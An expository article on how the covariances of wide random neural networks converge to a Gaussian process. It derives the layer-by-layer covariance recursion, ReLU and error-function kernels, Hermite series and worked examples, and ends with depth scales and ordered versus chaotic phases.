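# Tensor programs and the Gaussian-process limit of wide neural networks: how feature covariances are tracked across layers

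## Wide random networks, covariance and Gaussian processes

Tensor programs are a method for calculating how a very wide neural network behaves when its weights are random. Greg Yang's *Tensor Programs I* (2019) explains the method for feedforward and recurrent networks of almost any design. It generalises a result from the 1990s that the outputs of a random network approach a Gaussian process as its layers grow wider. A Gaussian process is a random function fully specified by its means and covariances. One can calculate those covariances from the network's design alone.

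### Networks with random weights

A neural network turns an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, into an output by passing it through layers of neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and adds a constant, its bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation, $h$. The neuron then applies a fixed function $\phi$, the activation function, and passes on the value $\phi(h)$, its activation. A common activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero; older networks often used S-shaped functions such as tanh. In a fully connected network, every neuron receives the activations of all the neurons in the layer before. If $h^l$ stands for the vector of pre-activations in layer $l$, the whole computation is

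$$h^1(x) = W^1 x + b^1, \qquad h^l(x) = W^l \phi(h^{l-1}(x)) + b^l \quad (l \ge 2),$$

where the matrix $W^l$ holds the weights, the vector $b^l$ holds the biases, and $\phi$ acts on each coordinate separately. The width $n$ is the number of neurons in a layer. The depth $L$ is the number of hidden layers, those between input and output, so the output is $h^{L+1}$.

Random initialisation draws each weight and bias independently with mean zero, and training then adjusts them step by step to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. Theoretical work usually assumes Gaussian draws, an assumption that *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes as almost uniform across the literature. Here the biases have variance $\sigma_b^2$ and the weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/n$, or $\sigma_w^2/d$ in the first layer, where $d$ is the number of inputs.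 Both $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ stay fixed as $n$ grows.

Dividing the weight variance by $n$ keeps the pre-activations at a stable size. A pre-activation is a sum of $n$ terms, each a weight times an activation, and the variances of the terms add because the weights are independent. Suppose $n = 1000$, the weights have variance 1, and the incoming activations have an average square of 1. The pre-activations then have variance 1000. ReLU sets the negative half to zero, which leaves an average square of 500, so the pre-activations in the next layer have variance 500,000. With weights of variance $\sigma_w^2/n$, the weighted sum has variance $\sigma_w^2$ times the average squared activation, whatever the width. Dividing by $n^2$ would make the weighted sum vanish as $n$ grew, leaving only the bias. For ReLU networks a standard choice is $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, which exactly offsets ReLU's halving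 of the average square.

### Covariance and Gaussian processes

The covariance of two random quantities $U$ and $V$ is the expected product of their deviations from their means. When both means are zero, as they mostly are here, it is $\mathbb{E}[UV]$. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation $\rho$, which lies between $-1$ and $1$.

A random vector is jointly Gaussian if every weighted sum of its entries has a Gaussian distribution (counting a constant as a Gaussian of variance zero). This is a stronger condition than each entry being Gaussian. For example, let $U$ be a standard Gaussian number, and let $V$ equal $U$ if an independent fair coin lands heads and $-U$ if it lands tails. $V$ is also Gaussian and has zero covariance with $U$, but $U + V$ is not Gaussian, because it equals zero half the time without being constant. The means and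 the covariance matrix of a jointly Gaussian vector determine its entire distribution, and any two of its entries with zero covariance are independent.

A Gaussian process extends the Gaussian distribution from vectors to functions. A random function $f$ is a Gaussian process if, for any finite set of inputs, the values of $f$ at those inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its mean function and kernel specify it completely. The mean function gives the mean of $f(x)$ at each input $x$, and the kernel gives the covariance of $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ for each pair of inputs.

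Suppose the values $f(x_1)$, $f(x_2)$ and $f(x_3)$ of a Gaussian process each have mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation is 0.9 between the values at $x_1$ and $x_2$, 0.3 between those at $x_2$ and $x_3$, and 0 between those at $x_1$ and $x_3$. Observing $f(x_1) = 2$ moves the expected value of $f(x_2)$ from 0 to 1.8 and reduces its standard deviation from 1 to about 0.44, but leaves the distribution of $f(x_3)$ unchanged. When the kernel value for two inputs is high, the function's value at one constrains its value at the other, so the kernel describes which inputs the function treats alike.

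### Neal's argument for one hidden layer

Two probability theorems connect wide networks to Gaussian processes. By the law of large numbers, the average of $n$ independent copies of a random quantity approaches the quantity's expected value as $n$ grows. By the central limit theorem, the sum of $n$ independent copies of a mean-zero random vector with finite variances, divided by $\sqrt{n}$, approaches a jointly Gaussian vector with the same covariance matrix as a single copy.

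Radford Neal, working at the University of Toronto in the mid-1990s, applied the central limit theorem to a network with one hidden layer and one output,

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j\, \phi(h_j(x)),$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the pre-activation of hidden neuron $j$ and $v_j$ is its output weight, of variance $\sigma_w^2/n$. Fix two inputs $x$ and $x'$. Neuron $j$ contributes $v_j \phi(h_j(x))$ to the first output and $v_j \phi(h_j(x'))$ to the second. It has its own incoming weights, its own bias and its own output weight, all independent of those of the other neurons, so the $n$ pairs of contributions are independent and have the same distribution. Each has mean zero, because $v_j$ does, and each is small, of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Their sum is therefore nearly jointly Gaussian when $n$ is large. The same reasoning works for three inputs or thirty, with longer vectors in place of the pairs, provided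 the set of inputs stays fixed while $n$ grows.

Adding up the covariances of the $n$ pairs, and then that of the bias, gives the kernel:

$$\Sigma^2(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(h(x))\,\phi(h(x'))\big].$$

The superscript 2 is a layer index, not a square. The expectation is over the pre-activations $h(x)$ and $h(x')$ of a single hidden neuron. With Gaussian weights, these are jointly Gaussian at any width, with covariance $\Sigma^1(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, x \cdot x'/d$. With one hidden layer, the formula for $\Sigma^2$ is exact even for a network of ten neurons. Width affects only how close the output distribution is to a Gaussian.

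The law of large numbers leads to the same place when the output weights are Gaussian, and shows more clearly what a finite network gets wrong. Freeze the hidden layer. The two outputs are now weighted sums of Gaussian numbers, so they are jointly Gaussian exactly, with covariance

$$\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2 \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \phi(h_j(x))\,\phi(h_j(x')).$$

The average over neurons in this expression is the empirical covariance of the layer. It changes a little with each draw of the hidden weights, so a finite network's outputs follow a mixture of Gaussians. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) write this mixture in *Lecture notes* as a weighted sum over possible covariances. As $n$ grows, the empirical covariance converges to its expected value and the mixture becomes a single Gaussian.

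For ReLU neurons whose pre-activations have variance 1, the average squared activation has mean 1/2. Its relative fluctuation from one draw to the next is $\sqrt{5/n}$ at width $n$, or about 22% at a width of 100 and 7% at a width of 1000. Cumulants measure how far this fluctuation moves the output from a Gaussian. The first cumulant of a distribution is its mean, the second is its variance (or covariance, for several variables), and all later ones are zero for a Gaussian. Here, with no output bias, the third cumulant of the output is zero by symmetry, and the fourth, divided by the variance squared, is $15/n$. That is 1.5 at a width of 10, half the value for a two-sided exponential distribution, and 0.015 at a width of 1000.

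Soon after Neal's work, Williams's *Computing with infinite networks* tested the approximation by comparing the predictions of finite networks with a single input and an S-shaped activation function to those of the matching Gaussian process. Roughly speaking, the networks needed hundreds of hidden neurons to perform similarly, although ten sometimes sufficed, depending on the data sample.

The argument fails if the contributions are not independent. In Williams's example, the variance of the output weights is itself drawn at random, once for the whole network, so every contribution depends on it and the central limit theorem no longer applies. The argument also fails if the activations have infinite variance. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, construct an activation function that turns a Gaussian random variable into one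 with no defined mean. Any function that grows no faster than linearly avoids this problem, including all those in common use.

Joint Gaussianity also matters for a network with several outputs. Two outputs share the same hidden neurons, so at finite width they are uncorrelated but still dependent, rather like $U$ and $V$ above, because unusually large hidden activations tend to increase the magnitude of both. In the infinite-width limit they are jointly Gaussian with zero covariance, and therefore independent, as Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*.

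### What the covariance is good for

The kernel determines the joint distribution of the outputs on any fixed set of inputs, over random initialisations of the network. Williams worked out the case where the activation function is the error function, an S-shaped curve running from $-1$ to $1$, and the inputs are large enough that most hidden neurons have outputs near $-1$ or $1$. The expectation in the kernel is then approximately $1 - 2\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two inputs. With $\sigma_w^2 = 1$ and no output bias, the outputs have covariance of about 1/3 for inputs 60 degrees apart and about 0 for inputs at right angles. For opposite inputs the covariance is close to $-1$, so nearly every such network returns at $-x$ roughly the negative of what it returns at $x$.

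Neal wanted the limit for Bayesian inference, which begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible answers, and updates it on data. For a neural network, it is natural to put the prior on the weights, but a single weight has no meaning that anyone could hold a belief about. Predictions depend on the prior that the weights induce over functions, and in the wide limit this is a Gaussian process. Neal proved that the process exists but did not give its covariance function, or kernel, which Williams derived for two activation functions. With the kernel, exact Bayesian prediction from $P$ training examples takes ordinary linear algebra, with computing time that grows as $P^3$, instead of a long simulation over all the weights. Williams remarked that computing with infinite networks may be easier than computing with finite ones.

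Finite Bayesian networks can be close enough to their Gaussian-process limit for the limit to be a practical substitute. Matthews and colleagues compared the two on six datasets, using an asymptotically exact sampling method for the finite networks, and found close agreement on five. The sampling was slow, so they tested only small networks and small datasets.

The kernel is also useful outside Bayesian methods because it describes an ordinary network at initialization. It shows whether the chosen $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ make signals grow or shrink through the layers, and whether different inputs stay distinguishable. A network in which all inputs look alike by the last layer is hard to train, and one can see this from the covariance before training.

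### Random weights or random inputs

A probability statement about a network can refer to randomness in its weights or in its inputs. The results above hold the inputs $x$ and $x'$ fixed and describe how the outputs vary across networks with randomly drawn weights. We can instead fix the weights of one network and ask how its neurons vary across random inputs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study this second problem in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They borrow two terms from statistical physics, calling an average over the choice of weights "annealed" and an average over inputs for one given set of weights "quenched".

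The covariance between neurons depends on whether the weights or the inputs are random, as a single layer without biases or an activation function shows. Let neuron $i$ compute $h_i = w_i \cdot x$, where $w_i$ is its vector of $n$ weights. If $x$ is fixed and the weights are random, the covariance of two different neurons $h_i$ and $h_j$ is exactly zero. If the weights are fixed and the entries of $x$ are independent standard Gaussians, the covariance is $w_i \cdot w_j$, which depends on the particular weights and has a typical size of $\sigma_w^2/\sqrt{n}$. For $\sigma_w^2 = 1$ and $n = 10{,}000$, that is about 0.01, which is small compared with each neuron's variance of about 1, but the layer has about 50 million such pairs. With random weights, the covariance matrix has one row for each input and, in the limit, is the same for every network of a given design. With random inputs, it has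 one row for each neuron and is specific to one network. Below, the weights are random and the inputs fixed unless stated otherwise.

### From one layer to any architecture

Neal suggested that deeper networks might behave in the same way, but a proof took more than two decades. In 2009 Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul published the correct covariance formula for deep networks, by an argument that Matthews and colleagues describe as erroneous. Lee and colleagues and Matthews and colleagues then presented the deep result at the same conference in 2018. Lee and colleagues let the layers become infinitely wide one after another, so each layer's input is already Gaussian by the time that layer's width goes to infinity. Matthews and colleagues let all the layers grow together. This is closer to real networks but harder to prove, because at any finite width the neurons of a later layer share the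 same random layer beneath them and are not independent. Others extended the result to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and Yang then replaced these separate proofs with a single theorem for any network that can be written as a list of a few basic operations. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (2026) added explicit bounds on the distance between such a network and its limit, of order one over the square root of the width.

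## The covariance recursion in a fully connected network

Neal's argument gives the covariance for one hidden layer. In a deeper network, one can repeat the calculation at each layer, using the covariance of the layer before it. The resulting formula is the covariance recursion.

### Deriving the recursion

Fix two inputs $x$ and $x'$. Neuron $i$ of layer $l \ge 2$ has the pre-activations

$$h^l_i(x) = \sum_{j=1}^n W^l_{ij}\,\phi(h^{l-1}_j(x)) + b^l_i, \qquad h^l_i(x') = \sum_{j=1}^n W^l_{ij}\,\phi(h^{l-1}_j(x')) + b^l_i .$$

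If we condition on all the pre-activations of layer $l-1$ for both inputs, the only randomness left in layer $l$ comes from $W^l$ and $b^l$, which are independent of everything below them. As in the earlier case of a frozen hidden layer, a neuron's two pre-activations, one for each input, are then jointly Gaussian with mean zero at any width. Each neuron in layer $l$ has its own row of $W^l$ and its own bias, so these pairs are conditionally independent and identically distributed across neurons.

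The next step is to find the covariance of that pair. In the product of the two sums, any term with two different weights has expectation zero, and a squared weight has expectation $\sigma_w^2/n$. What remains is

$$\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, \hat C^{l-1}(x,x'), \qquad \hat C^{l-1}(x,x') = \frac1n \sum_{j=1}^n \phi(h_j^{l-1}(x))\,\phi(h_j^{l-1}(x')),$$

where $\hat C^{l-1}$ is the empirical covariance of layer $l-1$. All the influence of the lower layers on layer $l$ passes through this average.

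Finally, let $n$ grow. Suppose that the neurons of layer $l-1$ are independent and that each has jointly Gaussian pre-activations with covariance $\Sigma^{l-1}$. By the law of large numbers the average then converges to an expectation, and the covariance of layer $l$ becomes a fixed number:

$$\Sigma^l(x,x') = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(z)\,\phi(z')\big] + \sigma_b^2, \qquad (z,z') \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0, \begin{pmatrix} \Sigma^{l-1}(x,x) & \Sigma^{l-1}(x,x') \\ \Sigma^{l-1}(x,x') & \Sigma^{l-1}(x',x') \end{pmatrix}\right).$$

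The recursion starts at the first layer, where $\Sigma^1(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, x\cdot x'/d$. Lee and colleagues note that the same equations appear in the mean field theory of random networks, an approach borrowed from physics.

### Neurons that share a random layer

The last step assumed independent neurons, but at finite width the neurons of every layer after the first share the random layer beneath them. If an unusual draw of $W^1$ makes $\hat C^1(x,x)$ ten per cent too large, the weighted sum in every neuron of layer 2 has a variance ten per cent too large, and averaging over more neurons of layer 2 does not remove the error. Matthews and colleagues make the related objection that at finite width the inputs to a deep layer are only approximately Gaussian, and that how quickly they approach the Gaussian limit might affect the layers above.

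We can avoid this difficulty by following the empirical covariances instead of the neurons. Given $\hat C^{l-1}$, the neurons of layer $l$ are independent and exactly Gaussian, so $\hat C^l$ is an average of $n$ independent terms and lies within about $1/\sqrt n$ of its conditional expectation. For the usual activation functions, that expectation is a continuous function of $\hat C^{l-1}$. So if $\hat C^{l-1}$ is close to its limit and $n$ is large, $\hat C^l$ is also close to its limit. The first layer's covariance is close to its limit, and the errors stay small in later layers because the depth is fixed. Lee and colleagues give a version of this argument in an appendix. The argument does not depend on the order in which the layers widen.

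The full proof by Matthews and colleagues instead uses a central limit theorem for exchangeable variables, whose joint distribution does not change when they are reordered. Their theorem covers every continuous activation function that grows at most linearly. The limit is the same even if the layers widen at very different rates, for instance one as $n$ and the next as $n^2$.

### Two inputs at a time

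The expectation in the recursion depends on three numbers from the layer below: the variance at $x$, the variance at $x'$ and the covariance between them. Other inputs don't affect these numbers, so one can compute the covariance matrix of any set of inputs one entry at a time. For 1000 inputs, the matrix has 500,500 distinct entries per layer. These entries determine the entire limiting distribution because the limit is a Gaussian process with mean zero. A non-Gaussian process could have further structure among three or four inputs that pairwise covariances don't capture.

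In the limit, pre-activations are jointly Gaussian across neurons as well as inputs. For example, two neurons of layer $l$ and three inputs give six pre-activations, which form a Gaussian vector in the limit. Its $6 \times 6$ covariance matrix has the same $3 \times 3$ block $\Sigma^l$ twice on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the two neurons are independent. The limit holds for any fixed number of neurons and inputs, but this result does not cover all $n$ neurons at once.

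Without joint Gaussianity across inputs, the recursion would give wrong answers, because the covariance of one layer would not be enough to determine that of the next. For example, the standard Gaussians $U$ and $V = \pm U$, where the sign is random and independent of $U$, are uncorrelated but not jointly Gaussian. For ReLU, $\mathbb{E}[\phi(U)\phi(V)]$ is $1/4$, because half the time the product is $\phi(U)^2$, which has mean $1/2$, and otherwise it is zero. For two independent standard Gaussians, which also have covariance zero, the expectation is $1/(2\pi)$, or about 0.159.

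### Closed forms for ReLU and the error function

Let $q$ and $q'$ be the variances of $z$ and $z'$, let $\rho$ be their correlation, and let $\theta = \arccos\rho$. One can write $z = \sqrt{q}\; w\cdot e$ and $z' = \sqrt{q'}\; w\cdot e'$, where $w$ is a vector of two independent standard Gaussians and $e$ and $e'$ are unit vectors at an angle $\theta$. For ReLU, the product $\phi(z)\phi(z')$ is nonzero only when $w$ makes an acute angle with both $e$ and $e'$. Those directions form an arc of length $\pi - \theta$ on a circle of length $2\pi$. Integrating the product of the two cosines over the arc, and using the fact that $w$ has mean squared length 2, gives

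$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)\phi(z')] = \frac{\sqrt{q q'}}{2\pi}\,\big(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big).$$

When $\theta = 0$ and $q = q'$, this equals $q/2$, so the average square is halved, and $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ offsets this. When $\theta = \pi$, it is zero because $z$ and $z'$ always have opposite signs.

This is the arc-cosine kernel of Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, apart from a factor of two. They derived it for activation functions equal to $u^r$ for positive $u$ and zero otherwise, so $r = 0$ gives a step function and $r = 1$ gives ReLU. They made an error in extending it to several layers. They treated a layer as a map from inputs to features and applied the map to its own output, although the output generally has a different dimension from the input and may be infinite-dimensional. In their image-classification experiments, multilayer kernels performed well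 only when every layer above the first used $r = 1$. They suspected, without a formal explanation, that other choices lose or distort the size of the inputs. In the recursion, a variance $q$ becomes a multiple of $q^r$ at the next layer, so the step function removes differences in size between inputs and powers above 1 exaggerate them.

For the error function, a trick with added noise gives the answer. If $g$ is Gaussian with variance $1/2$, then $\mathrm{erf}(z)$ is the average over $g$ of the sign of $z + g$. So $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{erf}(z)\,\mathrm{erf}(z')]$ is the expected product of the signs of $z+g$ and $z'+g'$, with $g$ and $g'$ independent. Two jointly Gaussian numbers with mean zero and correlation $c$ have opposite signs with probability $\arccos(c)/\pi$, so the expected product of their signs is $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin c$. The added noise raises each variance by $1/2$ and leaves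 the covariance alone:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{erf}(z)\,\mathrm{erf}(z')] = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho\sqrt{qq'}}{\sqrt{(q+\tfrac12)(q'+\tfrac12)}}.$$

Williams obtained this arcsine kernel differently, by inserting an extra parameter into the integral and differentiating with respect to it.

In the ReLU formula the variances only multiply the result, so without biases the correlation at one layer depends only on the correlation at the layer before. For the error function it also depends on the variance. For example, if two inputs have correlation 0.5 and equal variance, and there are no biases, the next correlation is still close to 0.5 when the variance is very small, because the error function is almost a straight line over the relevant range. The next correlation is 0.466 when the variance is 1, and it approaches 1/3 as the variance becomes very large, as in the large-input case that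 Williams worked out.

Closed forms also exist for some other activation functions. *Avoiding Kernel Fixed Points* (2020) derives them for ELU and GELU, two smoother relatives of ReLU. Where no formula is available, one can integrate numerically, as Lee and colleagues did for tanh. Computing a separate two-dimensional integral for every pair of inputs at every layer would be very slow, since 1000 inputs and ten layers require about five million integrals. Lee and colleagues rescaled all inputs to the same length, so that every input has the same variance at a given layer and the integral depends only on that variance and a correlation. They then tabulated the integral once on a grid and interpolated between the entries. For ReLU, the interpolated values agreed closely with the exact formula.

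### The Hermite series

For a general activation function there is also a series in powers of the correlation. It uses the normalised Hermite polynomials $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$ (with a subscript only, and not to be confused with the pre-activations $h^l$). The first three are $1$, $x$ and $(x^2-1)/\sqrt2$, and the rest follow from

$$h_{k+1}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{k+1}}\,h_k(x) - \sqrt{\frac{k}{k+1}}\;h_{k-1}(x),$$

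as *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (2023) sets out. If $X$ and $Y$ are standard Gaussians with correlation $\rho$, then $\mathbb{E}[h_j(X)h_k(Y)]$ equals $\rho^k$ when $j = k$ and zero otherwise. To see why, note that the exponential $e^{tx - t^2/2}$ has the expansion $\sum_k t^k h_k(x)/\sqrt{k!}$. The expectation of $e^{tX - t^2/2}\,e^{sY - s^2/2}$ is $e^{\rho s t}$, which contains only equal powers of $s$ and $t$. Matching the coefficients on the two sides gives the rule.

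Now expand the activation function as $\phi(\sqrt q\,x) = \sum_k a_k(q)\,h_k(x)$, with coefficients $a_k(q) = \mathbb{E}[\phi(\sqrt q X)\,h_k(X)]$. All the cross terms vanish, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)\phi(z')] = \sum_{k=0}^\infty a_k(q)\,a_k(q')\,\rho^k.$$

Each coefficient is a one-dimensional integral, and for a given variance the same coefficients apply at every correlation. When the two variances are equal, the coefficients of the series are squares, so they cannot be negative. The covariance therefore increases with $\rho$ for positive $\rho$, whatever the activation function, as *Effect of Activation Functions on the Training of Overparametrized Neural Nets* (2019) notes. The $k = 0$ term is the squared mean of the activation, and it is the only term left when $\rho = 0$. An activation function with a nonzero mean thus turns uncorrelated pre-activations into correlated ones at the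 next layer.

Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2016), in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*, call the series, as a function of $\rho$ at variance 1, the dual activation of $\phi$. For ReLU multiplied by $\sqrt2$, which has the same effect as $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, the dual activation is

$$\frac1\pi + \frac{\rho}{2} + \frac{\rho^2}{2\pi} + \frac{\rho^4}{24\pi} + \cdots$$

At $\rho = 1$ the full series sums to 1, and the four terms shown sum to 0.991. The error is far smaller for smaller correlations. *Fast Neural Kernel Embeddings for General Activations* (2022) uses truncated series of this kind and bounds the error using the coefficients' decay rate, which is faster for smoother activation functions.

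If an activation function is normalised to have average square 1, the squares of its coefficients $a_k$ add up to 1, so we can treat $a_k^2$ as the probability that a parent has $k$ children. *Mehler's Formula, Branching Process, and Compositional Kernels of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses this to match a network to a branching process, a random family tree in which each generation corresponds to one layer of the network.

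The slow decay for ReLU comes from its kink at zero, which also limits the smoothness of the functions associated with the kernel. Holzmüller and Schölpple (2025), in *Beyond ReLU*, study which functions a kernel method can represent with a deep network's kernel, for inputs on a sphere. If the activation function is continuous and smooth everywhere except at zero, this space of functions is essentially the same at every depth, under mild conditions on the biases and the activation function. It depends on the lowest derivative that jumps at zero: the first for ReLU, the second for the standard ELU. For polynomial activation functions, the space changes with depth. With a quadratic activation function and random biases, three hidden layers give all polynomials up to degree 8, and each further layer doubles the degree.

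### A worked example with ReLU

Take a ReLU network with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, no biases and two input coordinates, and let $x = (1,0)$ and $x' = (0,1)$. The first-layer variances are $\Sigma^1(x,x) = \Sigma^1(x',x') = 2 \cdot 1/2 = 1$. The inputs are orthogonal, so $\Sigma^1(x,x') = 0$.

With $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ the variance stays at 1 in every later layer. Covariance and correlation are then the same number, and the recursion reduces to

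$$\rho_l = \frac{1}{\pi}\big(\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta\big), \qquad \theta = \arccos \rho_{l-1}.$$

*Layer 2.* Since $\rho_1 = 0$, the angle is $\pi/2$, with sine 1 and cosine 0, so $\rho_2 = 1/\pi = 0.3183$. A direct calculation gives the same value. The two pre-activations in layer 1 are independent standard Gaussians, ReLU turns each into a variable with mean 0.3989, and $2 \times 0.3989^2 = 0.3183$.

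*Layer 3.* With $\rho_2 = 0.3183$ the angle is 1.2469, its sine is 0.9480, and $\pi - \theta = 1.8947$. Then

$$\rho_3 = \frac{0.9480 + 1.8947 \times 0.3183}{3.1416} = \frac{1.5511}{3.1416} = 0.4937.$$

The Hermite series gives the same value from four terms: $0.3183 + 0.1592 + 0.0161 + 0.0001 = 0.4937$.

*Layer 4.* With $\rho_3 = 0.4937$ the angle is 1.0544, its sine is 0.8696, and $\pi - \theta = 2.0872$. Then

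$$\rho_4 = \frac{0.8696 + 2.0872 \times 0.4937}{3.1416} = \frac{1.9001}{3.1416} = 0.6048.$$

| Layer | Variance | Correlation | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 90° |
| 2 | 1 | 0.318 | 71° |
| 3 | 1 | 0.494 | 60° |
| 4 | 1 | 0.605 | 53° |

In a very wide network with three hidden layers, layer 4 is the output. Across random initialisations, the outputs at $x$ and $x'$ have correlation 0.605, even though the inputs are orthogonal. If the output at $x$ is 1, the output at $x'$ has mean 0.605 and standard deviation 0.80. The correlation keeps rising with depth and approaches 1.

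A third input, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, has correlation 0.707 with each of the other two in layer 1 and 0.755 in layer 2. Adding it does not change the numbers in the table. Setting $\sigma_w^2 = 1$ would multiply the variance and covariance by an extra 1/2 at each layer without changing any correlation. Biases do change the correlations, because all inputs receive the same bias. With $\sigma_b^2 = 0.1$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, the original two inputs have variance 1.1 and covariance 0.1 in the first layer. In the second, they have variance 1.2 and covariance 0.502, so their correlation is 0.418 instead of 0.318.

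### Fresh weights at every layer

The derivation begins by fixing the activations of layer $l-1$ and treating $W^l$ as a freshly drawn Gaussian matrix. This is valid because no earlier layer uses $W^l$, so the activations for $x$ and $x'$ do not depend on it. Multiplying both activation vectors by the same $W^l$ correlates the two pre-activations, but the argument still holds.

A recurrent network, which processes a sequence by applying the same matrix $W$ at every step, breaks the condition. Its pre-activations at one step are $W$ times the previous step's activations, plus terms that do not involve $W$. Fixing those pre-activations, along with the activations and other terms that produced them, imposes $n$ linear equations on the entries of $W$. Given these equations, the entries are no longer independent Gaussians with mean zero, so the next multiplication by $W$ does not have the distribution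 that the derivation needs. Yang notes that Gaussian conditioning, which gives the exact distribution of a Gaussian matrix when some of its products with vectors are known, can repair the proof for recurrent networks. The recursion then holds in a modified form, but a network that uses both $W$ and its transpose can have pre-activations that are far from Gaussian.

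## What the recursion does over many layers

When each layer has its own independent weights, the covariance of a deep network comes from applying the covariance recursion once per layer. The width is taken to infinity first, and then the depth grows. For most values of $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$, the correlation between two inputs converges to a value that doesn't depend on the inputs. The number of layers this takes limits how deep a trainable fully connected network can be.

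### Where the variance settles

For a single input, write $q_l$ for the variance $\Sigma^l(x,x)$. The recursion becomes

$$q_{l+1} = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\sqrt{q_l}\,z)^2\big] + \sigma_b^2, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

A fixed point $q^*$ is a variance that this map leaves unchanged. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) works out the fixed points for tanh. With random biases ($\sigma_b^2 > 0$), there is exactly one fixed point, it is positive, and the variance approaches it from any starting value. Without biases, the variance goes to zero if $\sigma_w^2 < 1$ and to a positive value if $\sigma_w^2 > 1$. This is because tanh is almost the identity near zero, so each layer multiplies a small variance by about $\sigma_w^2$. Tanh outputs also lie between $-1$ and $1$, which keeps the variance below $\sigma_w^2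 + \sigma_b^2$.

Once the variance has reached $q^*$, the network has lost information about the input vector's length. A ReLU network without biases behaves differently, because each layer multiplies the variance by $\sigma_w^2/2$. At $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ every variance is a fixed point. Below 2 the variance shrinks to zero, and above 2 it grows without bound.

### The slope at correlation 1

Suppose two inputs both have variance $q^*$. Their correlation then follows the map

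$$R(\rho) = \frac{1}{q^*}\Big(\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)\phi(z')] + \sigma_b^2\Big),$$

where $z$ and $z'$ have variance $q^*$ and correlation $\rho$. Identical inputs stay identical, so $R(1) = 1$. What happens to nearly identical inputs depends on the slope of $R$ at that point. In the Hermite series, differentiating $\sum_k a_k^2\rho^k$ gives $\sum_k k\,a_k^2\rho^{k-1}$. Since the derivative of $h_k$ is $\sqrt{k}\,h_{k-1}$, this sum equals $q^*\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'(z)\phi'(z')]$. The slope at $\rho = 1$ is therefore

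$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,z)^2\big].$$

Each layer multiplies a small gap $1-\rho$ by $\chi_1$.

The slope also determines what happens to inputs that are far apart. The series has no negative coefficients, so for a nonlinear activation function $R$ curves upward between 0 and 1. If $\chi_1 \le 1$, the curve lies above the diagonal everywhere to the left of 1, so every correlation rises towards 1. If $\chi_1 > 1$, the curve passes below the diagonal just before 1 and crosses it once, at some $c^* < 1$. Every correlation strictly between $-1$ and 1 then approaches $c^*$. Poole and colleagues call $\chi_1 < 1$ the ordered phase and $\chi_1 > 1$ the chaotic phase. Many authors call the boundary, $\chi_1 = 1$, the edge of chaos.

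The error function gives a worked example, because its expectations have closed forms. Here $\chi_1 = 4\sigma_w^2/(\pi\sqrt{1+4q^*})$. With $\sigma_b^2 = 0.1$:

| $\sigma_w^2$ | $q^*$ | $\chi_1$ | Limiting correlation | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.388 | 0.797 | 1 | ordered |
| 1.55 | 0.726 | 1 | 1 | boundary |
| 3 | 1.82 | 1.33 | 0.325 | chaotic |

In the first network, two inputs at right angles end up almost indistinguishable. In the third, two inputs end up with correlation 0.325 whether they start nearly identical or at right angles.

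Poole and colleagues compared the maps with simulated tanh networks of 1000 neurons per layer and found close agreement. The variance usually settled within about 4 layers, while correlations took about 20, so one can set the variance to $q^*$ before studying the correlation. They also passed a circle of inputs through random networks. In the ordered phase the circle shrank towards a point, and in the chaotic phase it became a tangled curve whose total curvature grew exponentially with depth.

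### Depth scales and trainable depth

In the ordered phase, after $l$ layers the gap $1-\rho$ is proportional to $\chi_1^l = e^{-l/\xi}$, with

$$\xi = \frac{1}{|\ln \chi_1|}.$$

This is the depth scale, the number of layers over which the gap shrinks by a factor of $e$. It is 4.4 layers for the ordered network in the table, so 20 layers reduce the gap to about 1% of its original size. For $\chi_1 = 0.99$ it is about 100 layers. In the chaotic phase, the same formula gives the number of layers over which a very small gap grows by a factor of $e$, which is 3.5 in the example. The final approach to $c^*$ has its own scale, which depends on the slope of $R$ at $c^*$. In the example, that slope is 0.85, which gives a scale of 6.2 layers.

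In *Deep Information Propagation* (2016), Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues derived these scales and proposed that a network can learn only if information about its inputs reaches the output. They trained fully connected networks of many depths on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). On both datasets, training succeeded up to a depth of about six times the correlation scale. By that rule, the ordered network in the table should be trainable up to about 26 layers. The correlation scale becomes infinite at $\chi_1 = 1$, so arbitrarily deep networks should be trainable if they start close enough to the boundary.

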